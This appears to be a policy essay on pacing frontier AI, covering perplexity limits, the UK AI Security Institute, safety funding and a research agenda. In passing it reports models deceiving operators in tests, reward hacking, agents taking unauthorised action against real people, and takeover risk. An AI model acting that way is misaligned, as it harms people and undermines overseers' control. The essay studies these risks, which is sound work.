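Assessors would therefore have to estimate the risk from indirect evidence, such as how often models deceive their operators in tests and how often monitors catch them. A company could hide bad results or look for a lenient assessor. Lifland and colleagues also warn that a malicious or incompetent government could do more damage with this system than with their other options, because the judgments are subjective. A risk ceiling needs both risk evaluation and capability restraint, which *On restraining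 AI development for the sake of safety* (Carlsmith, 2026) treats as separate abilities.

### Perplexity

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers should use perplexity, which companies already track, to compare models and set shared safety standards. The measure is unrelated to the AI search engine Perplexity (KIberblick, *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen*, 2026).

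During pretraining, a model repeatedly predicts the next token of a text, which is a word or part of a word. Perplexity measures how well it predicts text it hasn't seen before:

loss = −(average of ln *p*), where *p* is the probability the model gave to each correct token

perplexity = e^loss

If a model gives every correct token a probability of one quarter, its perplexity is 4, the same as if it were guessing among four equally likely tokens. A lower perplexity is better, and perfect prediction gives a perplexity of 1.

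OpenAI tests its models on internal code that it keeps out of their training data. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that GPT-3.5's loss on this code was about 0.99, and that models began solving open mathematical problems when the loss reached about 0.76. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as most researchers do, perplexity fell from about 2.7 to 2.1.

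Under Pachocki's proposal, companies would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and promise not to cross each limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a particular milestone. On 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, gave a broader reason for such limits in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They argue for continuing to build smarter AI but limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that Altman and Brockman want developers to have safeguards in place before each step up. The two also wrote that OpenAI had paused the training and evaluation of its top models in September. According to The Rupture Brief, their essay doesn't name anyone outside the companies who would check compliance.

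One clear advantage of limiting perplexity rather than compute is that more efficient training methods don't weaken the limit. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a METR staff member who for this reason thinks perplexity is a much better basis for pacing than compute, though perhaps not exactly the right one.

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own losses and offered to work on shared measures, but named three drawbacks of loss as the basis for a limit. The first is that it leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which developers reward a model for good results. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) gives some of Kaplan's figures, which combine OpenAI's losses with scores on Anthropic's capability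 index:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A rule against any loss below 0.9 would have banned GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, even though o3 scores higher. Mowshowitz similarly points out that OpenAI's graph shows little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart. A limit set in 2023 just below GPT-4's loss might have allowed most of OpenAI's progress until late 2025. Pretraining has improved quickly again since then, so a limit would probably hold companies back more now.

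Kaplan's second objection is that a company can change its score by changing how it trains or tests a model. A limit would reverse the usual incentive, because a company close to the limit would want its model to look worse. It could pretrain the model on less code and teach it to program later. Companies are also difficult to compare, because each tests its models on its own private code and may divide text into tokens differently. The same loss can therefore mean different things at OpenAI and Anthropic. Kaplan thinks outsiders can compare how fast the companies' losses fall, but not the losses themselves.

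The third objection is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be more dangerous. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behaviour scores well, which can include reward hacking.

Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how much a perplexity limit would slow progress. Among open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity, capability rose 52 percent as fast as it did at the open-weight frontier (95 percent confidence interval: 35 to 75 percent). If the same held for the leading companies, a limit would at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov isn't sure it would hold, and companies that couldn't improve pretraining would probably put more effort into everything else.

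Kaplan would rather combine several measures, which according to oaoage include a model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. This is more sensible than relying on loss, although it gives companies more to dispute. Even in Pachocki's proposal, half of the rule depends on safety research. A company can calculate a model's loss to three decimal places, but somebody still has to decide what counts as good enough monitoring and devise a test for it.

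### What the accord and the draft law include

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence calls for some of the preparation needed to limit the pace of AI development, though it doesn't set a limit. Altman says the companies agreed under it to establish standards and best practices for safety, and he thinks discussing perplexity could help. Amodei says the accord also advocates steps similar to embedded evaluators. Evaluators inside companies could supply much of the information needed for a limit.

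The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the US Congress with one Republican backer, would go much further. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), it would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. It would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. To use that power, officials would have to choose a measure of capability and would face the same problems as Pachocki and Kaplan.

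Most of the draft's measures would start 18 months after it became law, so if Congress passed it in January 2027, they would begin in the middle of 2028. Amodei feared that a swarm could become able to take over the internet within 6 to 12 months, a period that ends in September 2027. Lifland and colleagues think the government could require a simple form of pacing with very little preparation, so a law could start with a crude limit and replace it once better measurements existed.

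### Would pacing be enough?

Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, he expects great benefits from the technology, and he believes companies can make the risks very small if they make the right choices. He says Anthropic would stop if it concluded that it couldn't build AI safely.

Mowshowitz (2026) replies in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei mostly asserts this last point instead of arguing for it. Mowshowitz accepts that good engineering and some caution solve most problems with today's systems, but doubts that Anthropic's standards would be good enough for superintelligence.

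Lifland wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible. The United States would use the pause to show China it was serious, and try hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, American companies would resume development as slowly as they could without losing. Leicht thinks a pause would probably be a blunder, because a country might have to resume later from a worse position.

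Amodei and Lifland disagree mostly about how long safety research will take. Amodei thinks a year or two of extra time could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland thinks making the risk very small will take many years of slowdown, even if AI systems help with the research. The AI Futures Project puts the American lead over China at four to eight months, and estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American development stopped.

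Domestic limits could gain the United States much of the time it needs if Amodei is right. They might gain slightly more time than the length of its lead, because slower American progress also leaves Chinese companies with less to copy or steal. But if Lifland is right, no domestic limit can last long enough, however well it is enforced. Larsen and Dean themselves think the year gained from their proposed compute cap would most likely be too short to prevent an AI takeover, and they want governments to use it to negotiate something more durable.

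## What are the reasons for keeping AI safety narrow?

Even if deployment pace, investment and infrastructure affect how much harm AI does, AI safety researchers may be the wrong people to work on them. Other experts may understand them better, safety researchers may be unable to change them, or their attempts to do so may do damage.

### Other experts know more

The argument from expertise runs as follows:

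1. Good research on a subject requires training in it.
2. AI safety researchers know how models work, while economists, energy analysts and political scientists know about investment, power grids and treaties.
3. So AI safety researchers should leave those subjects to the others.

Both premises are largely true, but the conclusion follows only if the other experts will answer the questions that matter for safety without being asked. Sometimes they do, as when the International Energy Agency forecasts how much electricity data centres will use, and safety researchers would gain little by repeating that work.

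In other cases nobody has the answer. In *Navigating the uncharted* (2025), the UK's AI Security Institute reported a lack of reliable data on how people in different sectors use advanced AI and what effects this has. The institute, a government body that tests frontier models, set up a Societal Resilience team to find out by collecting data on real use and running experiments with users. This work needs social scientists as well as people who understand models.

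Some questions also fall between disciplines. Gan's calculations about pausing, for example, relied on other people's judgments of how productive safety research is.

The institute has funded outside researchers to study AI's effects on society, without its model evaluators having to become economists. It received more than 300 applications for these grants. According to the institute's *Strengthening AI resilience*, over 150 external reviewers cut the applications to 82, and an expert panel assessed those before the institute chose 20. One grant winner at the University of Nottingham is working out how to investigate AI incidents that affect whole systems. Another project involves the research centre of Britain's workplace safety regulator and covers AI in hazardous industries.

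### Researchers can't change the pace

One argument for a narrow scope is that markets and governments set the pace of AI, and safety researchers can't influence either. On this view, researchers should work on problems where their effort can make a difference.

The reaction to Dario Amodei's September 2026 call for a slowdown seems to support this. TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier* reported that Elon Musk called Amodei "right", but that President Trump refused to slow down because China would catch up. John Strand, who owns a security company, told TechRadar that he couldn't see how meaningful restrictions would work unless governments and the main labs moved in the same direction.

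Carlsmith replies that a low chance of success doesn't make an effort worthless. Its worth depends on how much it raises that chance, how valuable success would be, and what else the same people could have done. Suppose a year's slowdown would lower the risk of catastrophe by 4 percentage points, and a project would raise the chance of that slowdown by one in a thousand. On average, the project lowers the risk by 0.004 points. That sounds tiny, but the effect of spending the same money on one more interpretability paper might sound tiny too. To show that work on pace is wasted, a critic has to make this comparison, not just point out that markets and governments are powerful.

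Carlsmith also thinks people rely too much on today's politics when they judge what is feasible. He borrows Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's example of the Second World War, in which the Allies mobilised 60 to 80 million people and spent about $6 trillion in today's money. Governments have also abandoned technologies that many people thought inevitable, including dozens of nuclear weapons programmes. These cases show what governments can do once they are convinced, but they are much weaker evidence that safety researchers can convince them.

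According to TechRadar, the chief executives began calling for a slowdown after Jacob Coxon, a leading researcher at Anthropic, resigned and warned the BBC that "we could all die in the immediate future". But Amodei gave other reasons for changing his mind, so the timing doesn't show that Coxon influenced him.

The argument is weaker against measurement, because officials who wanted to limit the growth of capabilities would need an existing way to measure it.

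### A wide field loses its standards

A third worry is that broadening AI safety would dilute its standards, which depend on members being able to recognise poor work. If the field included loans, power stations and treaties, few members could judge most of the work, and people with other aims could call their own work "safety" to win money or respect.

People suspect each other of misusing the word "safety". Kraus (2025), in *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety*, reports that the Republican senator Ted Cruz accused an AI policy non-profit of promoting "so-called 'safety' standards" in line with "Biden-era censorship". The forum post *Architects of Our Own Demise* makes nearly the opposite accusation, that OpenAI and Anthropic benefit from "lexical confusion" over safety. It argues that people who fear extinction assume safety research is meant to prevent it, and would be disheartened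 to learn that many safety researchers work on making current chatbots behave appropriately.

Keeping AI safety narrow wouldn't prevent confusion about what counts as safety, because the confusion also affects work on making chatbots behave, which is about as narrow and technical as the field gets. It arises because people don't specify which harm they hope to reduce, and by how much. Asking them to do so would also reveal the mislabelling if a campaigner objected to a data centre's noise and called that AI safety.

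The argument about standards assumes that every member of a field must be able to judge every other member's work, which isn't the case in medicine. A surgeon may not be able to spot the flaw in a study of an epidemic, but a journal can send the study to an epidemiologist, much as the British institute sent its grant applications to outside reviewers. A funder can also accept many subjects and still be strict about which come first. The institute's Societal Resilience team, for example, concentrates on serious harms that current or near-term frontier systems make possible and that it thinks it can track and reduce.

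Dilution is a more realistic danger if the field grows faster than it can find reviewers. A funder who can't tell good finance research from bad will probably pay for both.

### Taking sides costs access

The argument from political cost has three premises:

1. Safety researchers need access to companies' models, and they need governments of all parties to listen to them.
2. Taking sides on economic growth or data centres makes AI safety look partisan.
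3. Researchers who look partisan lose their access and their audience.

It concludes that they should avoid taking sides.

The first premise is true of the British institute. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) explains that the institute has no legal power to make companies share their models and relies on their goodwill. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) describes it as treading "a delicate path" while calls for regulation grow louder. Individual researchers may also have influence to lose. *Let's think about slowing down AI* includes, among the common arguments against slowing AI, the claim that safety-minded people who work on capabilities can push their companies towards safer choices, but a company might not hire people it saw as opponents.

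American politics provides some evidence for the third premise. Kraus writes that some Republicans believe "AI safety" is a euphemism for left-wing social policy. In 2025 the Trump administration renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and told it to guard against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology.

The second premise is the doubtful one. The administration wanted the government's AI risk guidance to drop misinformation, diversity and climate change, none of which is about the pace of development. Data centres don't divide the parties neatly. In 2026 the Republican governor of Texas and the Democratic governor of New York both paused environmental permits for them.

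Governments also turn away from safety for reasons that have little to do with researchers. Kraus points out that France proposed extending the EU's AI Act to general-purpose models, but joined Germany and Italy in opposing such rules about 18 months later, in late 2023. In between, the French start-up Mistral raised €105 million. One of its co-founders, a former digital minister, warned that the Act could kill the company. Safety researchers probably could not have prevented this by keeping quiet about growth.

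### What the British institute stopped doing

Britain's AI Safety Institute opened in November 2023 and at first concentrated on models, but in 2024 it decided to look beyond them. Its *Systemic AI safety fast grants* explained that risk depends on "the systems and infrastructure" in which models operate, as well as on the models. Its *Systemic AI Safety Grants FAQ* (2024) described the aim as helping society to "better manage the changes AI might bring". Ministers promised £8.5 million in the UK government's *Research programme to ensure UK economy uses AI to grow safely*, to be released in phases, with £4 million in the first.

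Even then, the institute took the pace of development as given. In *Advancing the field of systemic AI safety*, it assumed that models would become "increasingly capable, personalized, and interconnected", and asked researchers how to protect society as this happened.

On 14 February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, announced the new name in Munich and said that Britain rejected "the doomsayers and the pessimists" (*Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*). A few days earlier, at a summit in Paris, the US vice president, JD Vance, had criticised "hand-wringing about safety".

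According to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the institute would focus on threats such as weapons, cyber-attacks and crime, and no longer on bias or freedom of speech. The press release also announced a partnership between the government and Anthropic, whose models the institute tests. Kyle said the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start.

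They were mostly right about the work. Kyle (2025) told a parliamentary committee ten days later that his department would handle bias, and that the institute had to consider risks from "the models themselves" as well as from criminals. The institute's *Our Research Agenda*, from May 2025, still included societal resilience and human influence among its six areas of risk. *Updates on AISI's work* lists the institute's posts up to October 2026.

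| Subject | What happened after the renaming |
|---|---|
| Bias and freedom of speech | No longer a focus of the institute |
| Systemic safety grants | 20 projects funded in April 2025, then closed to applications |
| Misinformation | More grants, and a study of chatbots and voters in 2025 |
| Effects on workers | More grants, and a productivity study in 2026 |
| How people use AI agents | An analysis of 177,000 agent tools in 2026 |
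| Loss of human control | Continued |
| Criminal misuse | A new team |

Kraus sees the change as a retreat from the institute's 2023 promise to study bias and misinformation. But its work on misinformation continued, and none of the posts it listed from before the renaming was about bias or freedom of speech. Its publications suggest that it mostly dropped work it had planned rather than work it had begun.

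Twenty projects at up to £200,000 each could have used all £4 million of the grants' first phase, but it is unclear what happened to the other £4.5 million. By September 2025 the institute's grants page listed no second phase, though it did list a new Challenge Fund that covered some of the same topics, including AI failures in finance, healthcare and energy.

The institute may also have shifted more slowly away from AI's effects on society. None of the 18 posts it listed between mid-June and late October 2026 was mainly about those effects, and most were about evaluation, cyber-attacks and control. But in those months the institute was also dealing with an incident in which AI agents it was testing took unauthorised action against real people. That incident is a simpler explanation for the choice of topics than a name change 16 months earlier.

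The government never said that it was responding to political pressure, though the timing suggests it was. If so, the pressure led ministers to disown two subjects with partisan associations, while research on deployment continued under the names "resilience" and "security". This is decent evidence that a government can narrow a remit for political reasons, but it gives little reason to think that studying deployment provokes governments. The institute also never campaigned to slow AI down, so its experience can't show how much backlash a campaign would provoke.

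A security remit isn't neutral either. In its *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* (2025), the AI Now Institute criticised the UK institute's partnership with the defence ministry's laboratory, arguing that military uses of frontier AI carry significant risks of their own. The Center for AI Policy was less concerned, writing in *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* that the name isn't worth arguing about as long as an institute works on both misuse and the systems' technical risks.

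Ministers can also change an institute's place in government for reasons unrelated to its research. In July 2026 the government scrapped Kyle's old department and moved AI policy to the Cabinet Office (MLex, *UK shifts AI policy in departmental reorganization, scraps tech ministry*, 2026), and the institute moved too.

A law requiring companies to give evaluators access would weaken the first premise, because researchers could then criticise a company without losing access to its models. Someone would have to campaign for that law, so it may make sense for some organisations to test models and others to do the political work.

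### Restraint can backfire

Some people fear that restraint would do more harm than good. If they are right, and researchers who study pace will end up promoting restraint, it might be better for them not to study pace.

Carlsmith favours being able to restrain AI development, but he gives a good account of how it could go wrong. Besides leaving the world exposed to other dangers for longer and creating an overhang, he worries about several effects:

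- **Concentrated power:** governments might merge AI projects into one, or let one country enforce the rules on everyone else.
- **A lost lead:** democracies might slow down while authoritarian states catch up, and perhaps gain lasting military dominance.
- **Conflict:** a country might enforce limits with cyber-attacks or air strikes on another's data centres.
- **Backlash:** a badly designed limit might polarise the public without making anyone safer.

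The first danger comes mainly from international agreements. Within a country, a regulator can approve AI systems without building any, as the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft without making them. Rival countries have no neutral regulator. An international body that had to approve the next American model would need to see how it worked, and some of its staff might pass the secrets to China. Any secret project there would then advance faster, and the pause would be harder to maintain. Governments could avoid the problem by sharing all their research, but the leader would lose its advantage. They could also let one side dominate, but that would give one government enormous power.

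Agreements that also restrict research on algorithms would need much more surveillance than agreements that only restrict chips. Carlsmith calls the surveillance needed to rule out secret projects with high confidence "extremely scary". He suggests dividing oversight among several bodies and giving their powers an expiry date. He also points out that unrestrained AI development could concentrate power too, so restraint could leave power either more or less concentrated than it would otherwise be.

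These are serious reasons to oppose some interventions, but not to avoid analyzing them, because it takes analysis to find out which ones have these effects. Studying restraint also doesn't always lead someone to promote all of it. Carlsmith studied it in his essay and came away with objections to several versions.

Analysis can do harm, though. Carlsmith notes that people who discuss AI safety often assume that a lead in AI brings permanent military supremacy, and that such talk could do harm if the assumption is wrong and perhaps even if it is right. Similarly, if researchers publish how quickly inspectors must catch a cheat, the cheat also learns how long he has. Researchers may sometimes need to give such results to governments without publishing them.

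### Nobody chose these people to set the pace

The pace of AI affects everyone, so the people who set it should answer to the public. Company executives shouldn't set it, because they answer mainly to investors. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, makes roughly this case against Amodei. He believes Amodei's concern is genuine, but notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Rules requiring every company to do the testing Anthropic already did would also give Anthropic an advantage.

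Karpf is particularly sceptical of embedded evaluators, whom Amodei compares to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf replies that bank supervisors are effective because the government requires them and can impose large fines. He also asks who would pay the evaluators. He has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000, so an evaluator with the same skills earning $80,000 would probably apply there eventually. He compares the evaluators to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited the energy company Enron before its collapse.

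Amodei named METR as an example. METR refuses donations from AI companies, which partly settles the question of who pays, but doesn't close the salary gap or give METR any legal power.

China also objected to whose interests the plan served. Amodei had written that a Chinese lead in AI would pose "grave danger" to the United States and the world. According to TechRadar, Beijing called the slowdown proposals "fearmongering" from a "Cold War playbook". The Chinese government has an interest in catching up, so its reaction isn't neutral. But a plan to preserve one country's lead is unlikely to persuade its rival, even if the danger is real.

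Both objections are good reasons for wider research by people independent of the companies. If outsiders don't study the subject, governments will have to rely on what companies choose to disclose, such as test scores on private code. Karpf argues that evaluators would have too little money, independence and authority, but a government could supply all three.

Research that includes both the United States and China might be harder to dismiss as an American tactic. The 2025 Singapore Consensus by Tegmark and colleagues, whose planning committee included Lan Xue of Tsinghua University in Beijing, lists forecasting AI's effects on society among its priorities. A similar group could measure how fast AI is advancing without proposing which country should stay ahead.

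Safety researchers are unelected, which is a reason they shouldn't decide the pace of AI deployment, investment and infrastructure themselves. That objection doesn't apply to measuring the pace or advising the people who decide it.

### Should the field work only on restraint?

Some people want to narrow the field in the opposite direction, with safety researchers giving up technical work to campaign for a long international ban on superintelligence. They argue that nobody will learn to align superintelligence in time and that only such a ban can prevent extinction.

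Carlsmith attributes a position close to this to Yudkowsky and Soares. Their institute said in a 2024 statement that humanity shouldn't attempt technical alignment "at its current level of cognitive ability". Carlsmith adds that Yudkowsky has supported interpretability research elsewhere, so Yudkowsky's view may be less absolute than the statement suggests.

Carlsmith disagrees with the second premise. He thinks there are realistic futures, both with and without much restraint, in which technical research is decisive. He doubts that a ban could last for decades, and if it lasts only a few years, somebody has to use that time to learn how to make AI safe. Technical research can also strengthen the case for restraint, for instance by showing that current models deceive their operators.

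He accepts that concentrating on a ban makes more sense for someone highly confident that nothing else can work, but that confidence has to be very high. Suppose a campaigner is 90 percent sure that only a decades-long ban can save humanity, and her work would raise the chance of such a ban from 2 to 3 percent. Suppose also that in the other 10 percent of cases, the same effort spent on technical research would raise the chance of survival from 50 to 60 percent. Either choice adds about one percentage point to humanity's overall chance of survival. To justify dropping technical research altogether, she would have to be even surer that it was hopeless, or expect much more from her campaign.

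## How would research priorities change?

If AI safety covered the pace of deployment, investment and infrastructure, the new research would need funding and researchers. Whether technical work would suffer depends on how much money and how many people the field has, and on which is scarcer.

### The size of the field

The most detailed headcount is over a year old. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that the equivalent of about 600 full-time staff worked on technical safety and 500 on non-technical work such as governance, policy and advocacy, up from 300 and 100 in 2022. The author looked at each organisation's staff page, LinkedIn and publications, then made "an intuitive guess". This method can miss people who work on safety only part of the time, and it gives Anthropic just 40 technical researchers. One commenter noticed that each recount had also raised the figures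 for earlier years, and suggested the true total might be 50 to 100 percent higher.

Few of these people work mainly on pace, investment or infrastructure. In this count, about 33 people, or 3 percent of the total, work at Epoch AI, the AI Futures Project and AI Impacts, which forecast AI progress or track its inputs. That is a minimum, because researchers at several governance centres study the same subjects part of the time.

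Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), updated on 1 November, lists 13 philanthropic funders. Its estimates add up to about $570 million given in 2025 and $1.85 billion expected in 2026. Many of the estimates are guesses, and some money is counted twice because one funder gives through another. The totals leave out spending by governments and AI companies. The 2026 total is about a quarter of 1 percent of what the four biggest technology companies expect to spend this year on data centres and other capital goods.

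More than half of the 2026 money comes from Coefficient Giving. It committed $168 million to technical safety, security and building up the field in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and it is on track for over $1 billion in 2026, according to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. Neither set of figures separates technical research from governance research. *A genealogy of AI safety* gives a rough idea of the balance by classifying events in the field's history. Work on foundations and strategy fell from 67 percent of events in 2005–2013 to 6 percent in 2024–2026, while technical safety rose to about 60 percent.

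Money is no longer the main limit on AI safety work; Coefficient Giving says staff time is. Manifund estimates that Coefficient has the equivalent of 75 staff working on AI safety, or one for every $13 million. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* describes dozens of philanthropists who hope to give away tens of billions of dollars within several years but depend on very few advisers. The post is a job advertisement, so it may exaggerate the shortage, but the ratio of staff to money supports its claim. Adding a new subject would therefore strain reviewers' time more than the budget.

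### Faster research or more time

A simple example shows how technical work and work on pace affect each other. Suppose that safety knowledge grows steadily, so that

halvings of risk = research rate × time

If researchers halve the remaining risk every 3 months and have 18 months before a dangerous model arrives, they halve it 6 times, which leaves 1/64 of the original risk. Better tools that made research 10 percent faster would raise this to 6.6 halvings, as would a policy that delayed the model by 1.8 months. Either would leave about 1/97 of the original risk.

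Each kind of work makes the other more valuable. If research went twice as fast, the same 1.8 months would give 1.2 extra halvings instead of 0.6. The choice between them depends on which gain takes fewer resources. Speeding up research by 10 percent would take about 60 more technical researchers if output grew in proportion to staff, or about 126 if it grew only with the square root of staff. It is much less clear what gaining 1.8 months would take. A campaign with a 1 percent chance of winning a six-month delay gains less than two days on average.

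Measuring the pace of AI can change whether more speed or more time looks better, even though measuring adds no time itself. If the dangerous model is 6 months away, 10 percent more speed gives 0.2 extra halvings, while 1.8 more months gives 0.6. Even a researcher who can't influence the pace would want to know how much time is left, because a two-year project is a poor choice with six months to go.

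Faster safety research and more time for it each make the other more valuable when progress is measured in halvings of risk, but not always when it is measured in percentage points of risk removed. Suppose the risk starts at 50 percent. After six halvings it is below 1 percent, and another 1.8 months removes only 0.27 percentage points. Doubling the research rate cuts that to about 0.007 points, because hardly any risk is left. But if one halving takes 36 months, the extra 1.8 months removes 1.2 points, and doubling the rate raises that to 1.7. Beyond about 1.4 halvings, faster research starts to make extra time less valuable. Which case applies depends on how productive safety research is, and nobody knows that.

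The example also leaves out diminishing returns, findings that stop applying to newer models, and the harm a delay can do. It assumes that safety research never makes models more capable and that researchers don't need to study stronger models.

### Three options for the field

| Scope | What funders pay for | Who does the work | What the field gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical work only | Alignment, interpretability, control and evaluation | Machine-learning researchers | Its own information about how much time the research has |
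| Technical work and analysis | Also data and models on pace, money and infrastructure | Also economists, forecasters, auditors and chip engineers | Reviewers' time, and some engineers who could do technical work |
| Both, plus advocacy or policy design | Also draft laws, treaty plans and campaigns | Also lawyers, diplomats and campaigners | Possibly some access to companies and some trust from governments |

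A field that did only technical work would still have neglected topics to study. Delaney and colleagues identified three on which AI companies had published little and had weak incentives to do more: deliberately flawed models for testing safety methods, interactions between AI systems, and systems that are safe by design. Outside funders could support those first. Technical work also has plenty of funding. Coefficient Giving recently approved its largest AI safety grant so far, $160 million for a new alignment organisation called Resolution, and its staff recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research.

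Adding analysis of deployment, investment and infrastructure is fairly cheap. Coefficient Giving's staff recommended $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which is roughly tripling its capacity and starting programmes on the economics of AI. That is about $23 million a year, or 2 percent of what Coefficient expects to commit to technical safety, security and field-building in 2026. Economists and other specialists can do most of this work, so it needn't take many people away from technical research. Verifying what chips are doing is an exception, because it needs security and hardware engineers whom technical groups also want.

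One organisation can do both technical research and governance work. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* describes a research group that is growing from 15 to more than 30 technical researchers while starting a technical governance division.

Advocacy grants are harder to evaluate. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main donor is the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, recommended $63 million of grants in its main 2026 round. Manifund lists speed limits, data-centre certification and off-switches among Tallinn's priorities. The fund's chief executive said the round's process had caused a backlash from some evaluators and delayed decisions. The fund now consults a panel of outside organisations on grants whose benefits and harms are disputed. Funders of contested work will probably need more of this kind of review, but they are already short of the staff time it requires.

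Advocacy also makes conflicts of interest matter more. In October 2026 Coefficient announced that when it or its main donors' foundation invests in AI companies, the shares will by default go to the Against Malaria Foundation, so that Coefficient's policy funding stays independent of the companies' profits. The rule is sensible for new investments, but it can't remove a donor's other ties to the industry.

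Policy design lies between analysis and advocacy. A lawyer might work out how to enforce a waiting period while hoping that no government ever needs one. Some organisations could therefore design policies while others campaign for them.

### A research agenda

The Singapore Consensus already includes some work on measuring pace. A wider agenda could start with these six projects:

| Project | What it would produce | Who holds the missing data |
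|---|---|---|
| Productivity of safety research | An estimate of how much a year of research lowers a measured failure rate | AI companies and research groups |
| AI's contribution to AI research | A regular figure for how much AI speeds up safety and capability research | AI companies |
| Incident rates | Harmful events per million uses, by setting and severity | AI companies for use; hospitals, banks and police for harm |
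| Safety cases that state scale | The number of uses, settings and permissions for which the argument holds | Developers and their business customers |
| Verification of compute use | An inspection method with a known chance of missing a violation | Developers, cloud companies and chipmakers |
| Effects of a financial shock | A list of the safety work that would stop if AI shares fell by half | Funders, and companies' finance departments |

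**Productivity of safety research** matters most for deciding what a delay is worth, but it seems to have the least evidence behind it. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) recommends that companies test models on both safety and capability tasks, and ask safety and capability staff how much AI helps them. This would show whether AI speeds up safety research as much as capability research. The paper suggests that it may not, because safety is harder to measure.

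A more direct test could build on experiments in which one group hides an objective in a model and another tries to find it. Researchers could repeat this with different team sizes and deadlines, and plot how often the teams succeed. The results would cover planted flaws, not catastrophes, but they would give regulators some evidence of how staffing and time affect the search.

Several teams already study **AI's contribution to AI research**. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how much AI research AI does itself, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its compute. *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, explains the first measure. Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and grouped them into categories. Its model Claude studied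 how staff did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated how automated it was. By August Claude led about 26 percent of the work, up from under 1 percent in February, but did none of the measured work entirely alone.

That 26 percent does not directly measure how much AI speeds up research. If AI did 26 percent of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, research would go only about 1.35 times as fast. The share also depends on what Anthropic counts. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026), AI-driven research used only about 12 percent of the company's research compute in one week of July. A regulator who wanted to limit the pace would need to know the size of the speed-up, and would want somebody other than Claude to check Claude's ratings.

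**Incident rates** require a count of uses as well as harms. If reported incidents double while use triples, the rate has fallen by a third, though news coverage would show only the doubling. Anthropic has published one figure that counts both events and uses. According to IT之家, Anthropic's monitoring system blocked about 1 in 47,000 of more than a billion agent actions in August 2026. But a blocked action isn't a harm, and a stricter monitor would raise the rate without any change in the agents.

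*Help us find founders for new AI safety projects* lists better incident tracking and reporting among the gaps a funder has identified. Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind*, a call for founders that opened in September, offers funding for new organisations and mentions aviation's incident investigators as a model. Manifund puts the funding at $200,000 to more than $200 million.

**Safety cases that specify the scale of use they cover** would make clear when a safety argument no longer applies. A failure that happens once in 10 million uses would occur about once every three years at 10,000 uses a day, so the company could investigate it properly. At 100 million uses a day, however, the company would face ten such failures daily.

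People can also check only a limited amount of a model's work. Each week Anthropic's after-the-fact monitoring flags about 100,000 transcripts, and people review about 50 of the most serious, or 1 in 2,000. If use grew tenfold and the number of reviewers stayed the same, they would review about 1 in 20,000 flagged transcripts. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) models this problem for the whole economy. In its model, the cost of automating a task keeps falling, but the cost of verifying the result depends on human time, so companies can profit from deploying work that nobody has checked. The paper also warns that AI checkers may share the blind spots of the systems they check.

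Kasneci and Kasneci recommend that safety cases report measurements over time under realistic working conditions. A developer could also include in its safety case a maximum number of uses and a minimum number of reviewers. FAR.AI has funding for formal safety cases, so it could test a template like this.

For **verification of compute use**, there are outside estimates but no proven inspection method. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains how its staff estimate the compute that five leading developers use for research and for running models. Such estimates can reveal a large shift in resources, but not a secret training run. A company could test how often inspectors would miss one by letting a team hide forbidden jobs among ordinary ones on a real cluster.

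The Survival and Flourishing Fund has announced a prize of $5 million to $20 million for inspections between frontier companies. The prize is aimed at security risks such as leaks, not at compute, but the inspectors would have to solve the same problem of examining a rival closely without learning its secrets.

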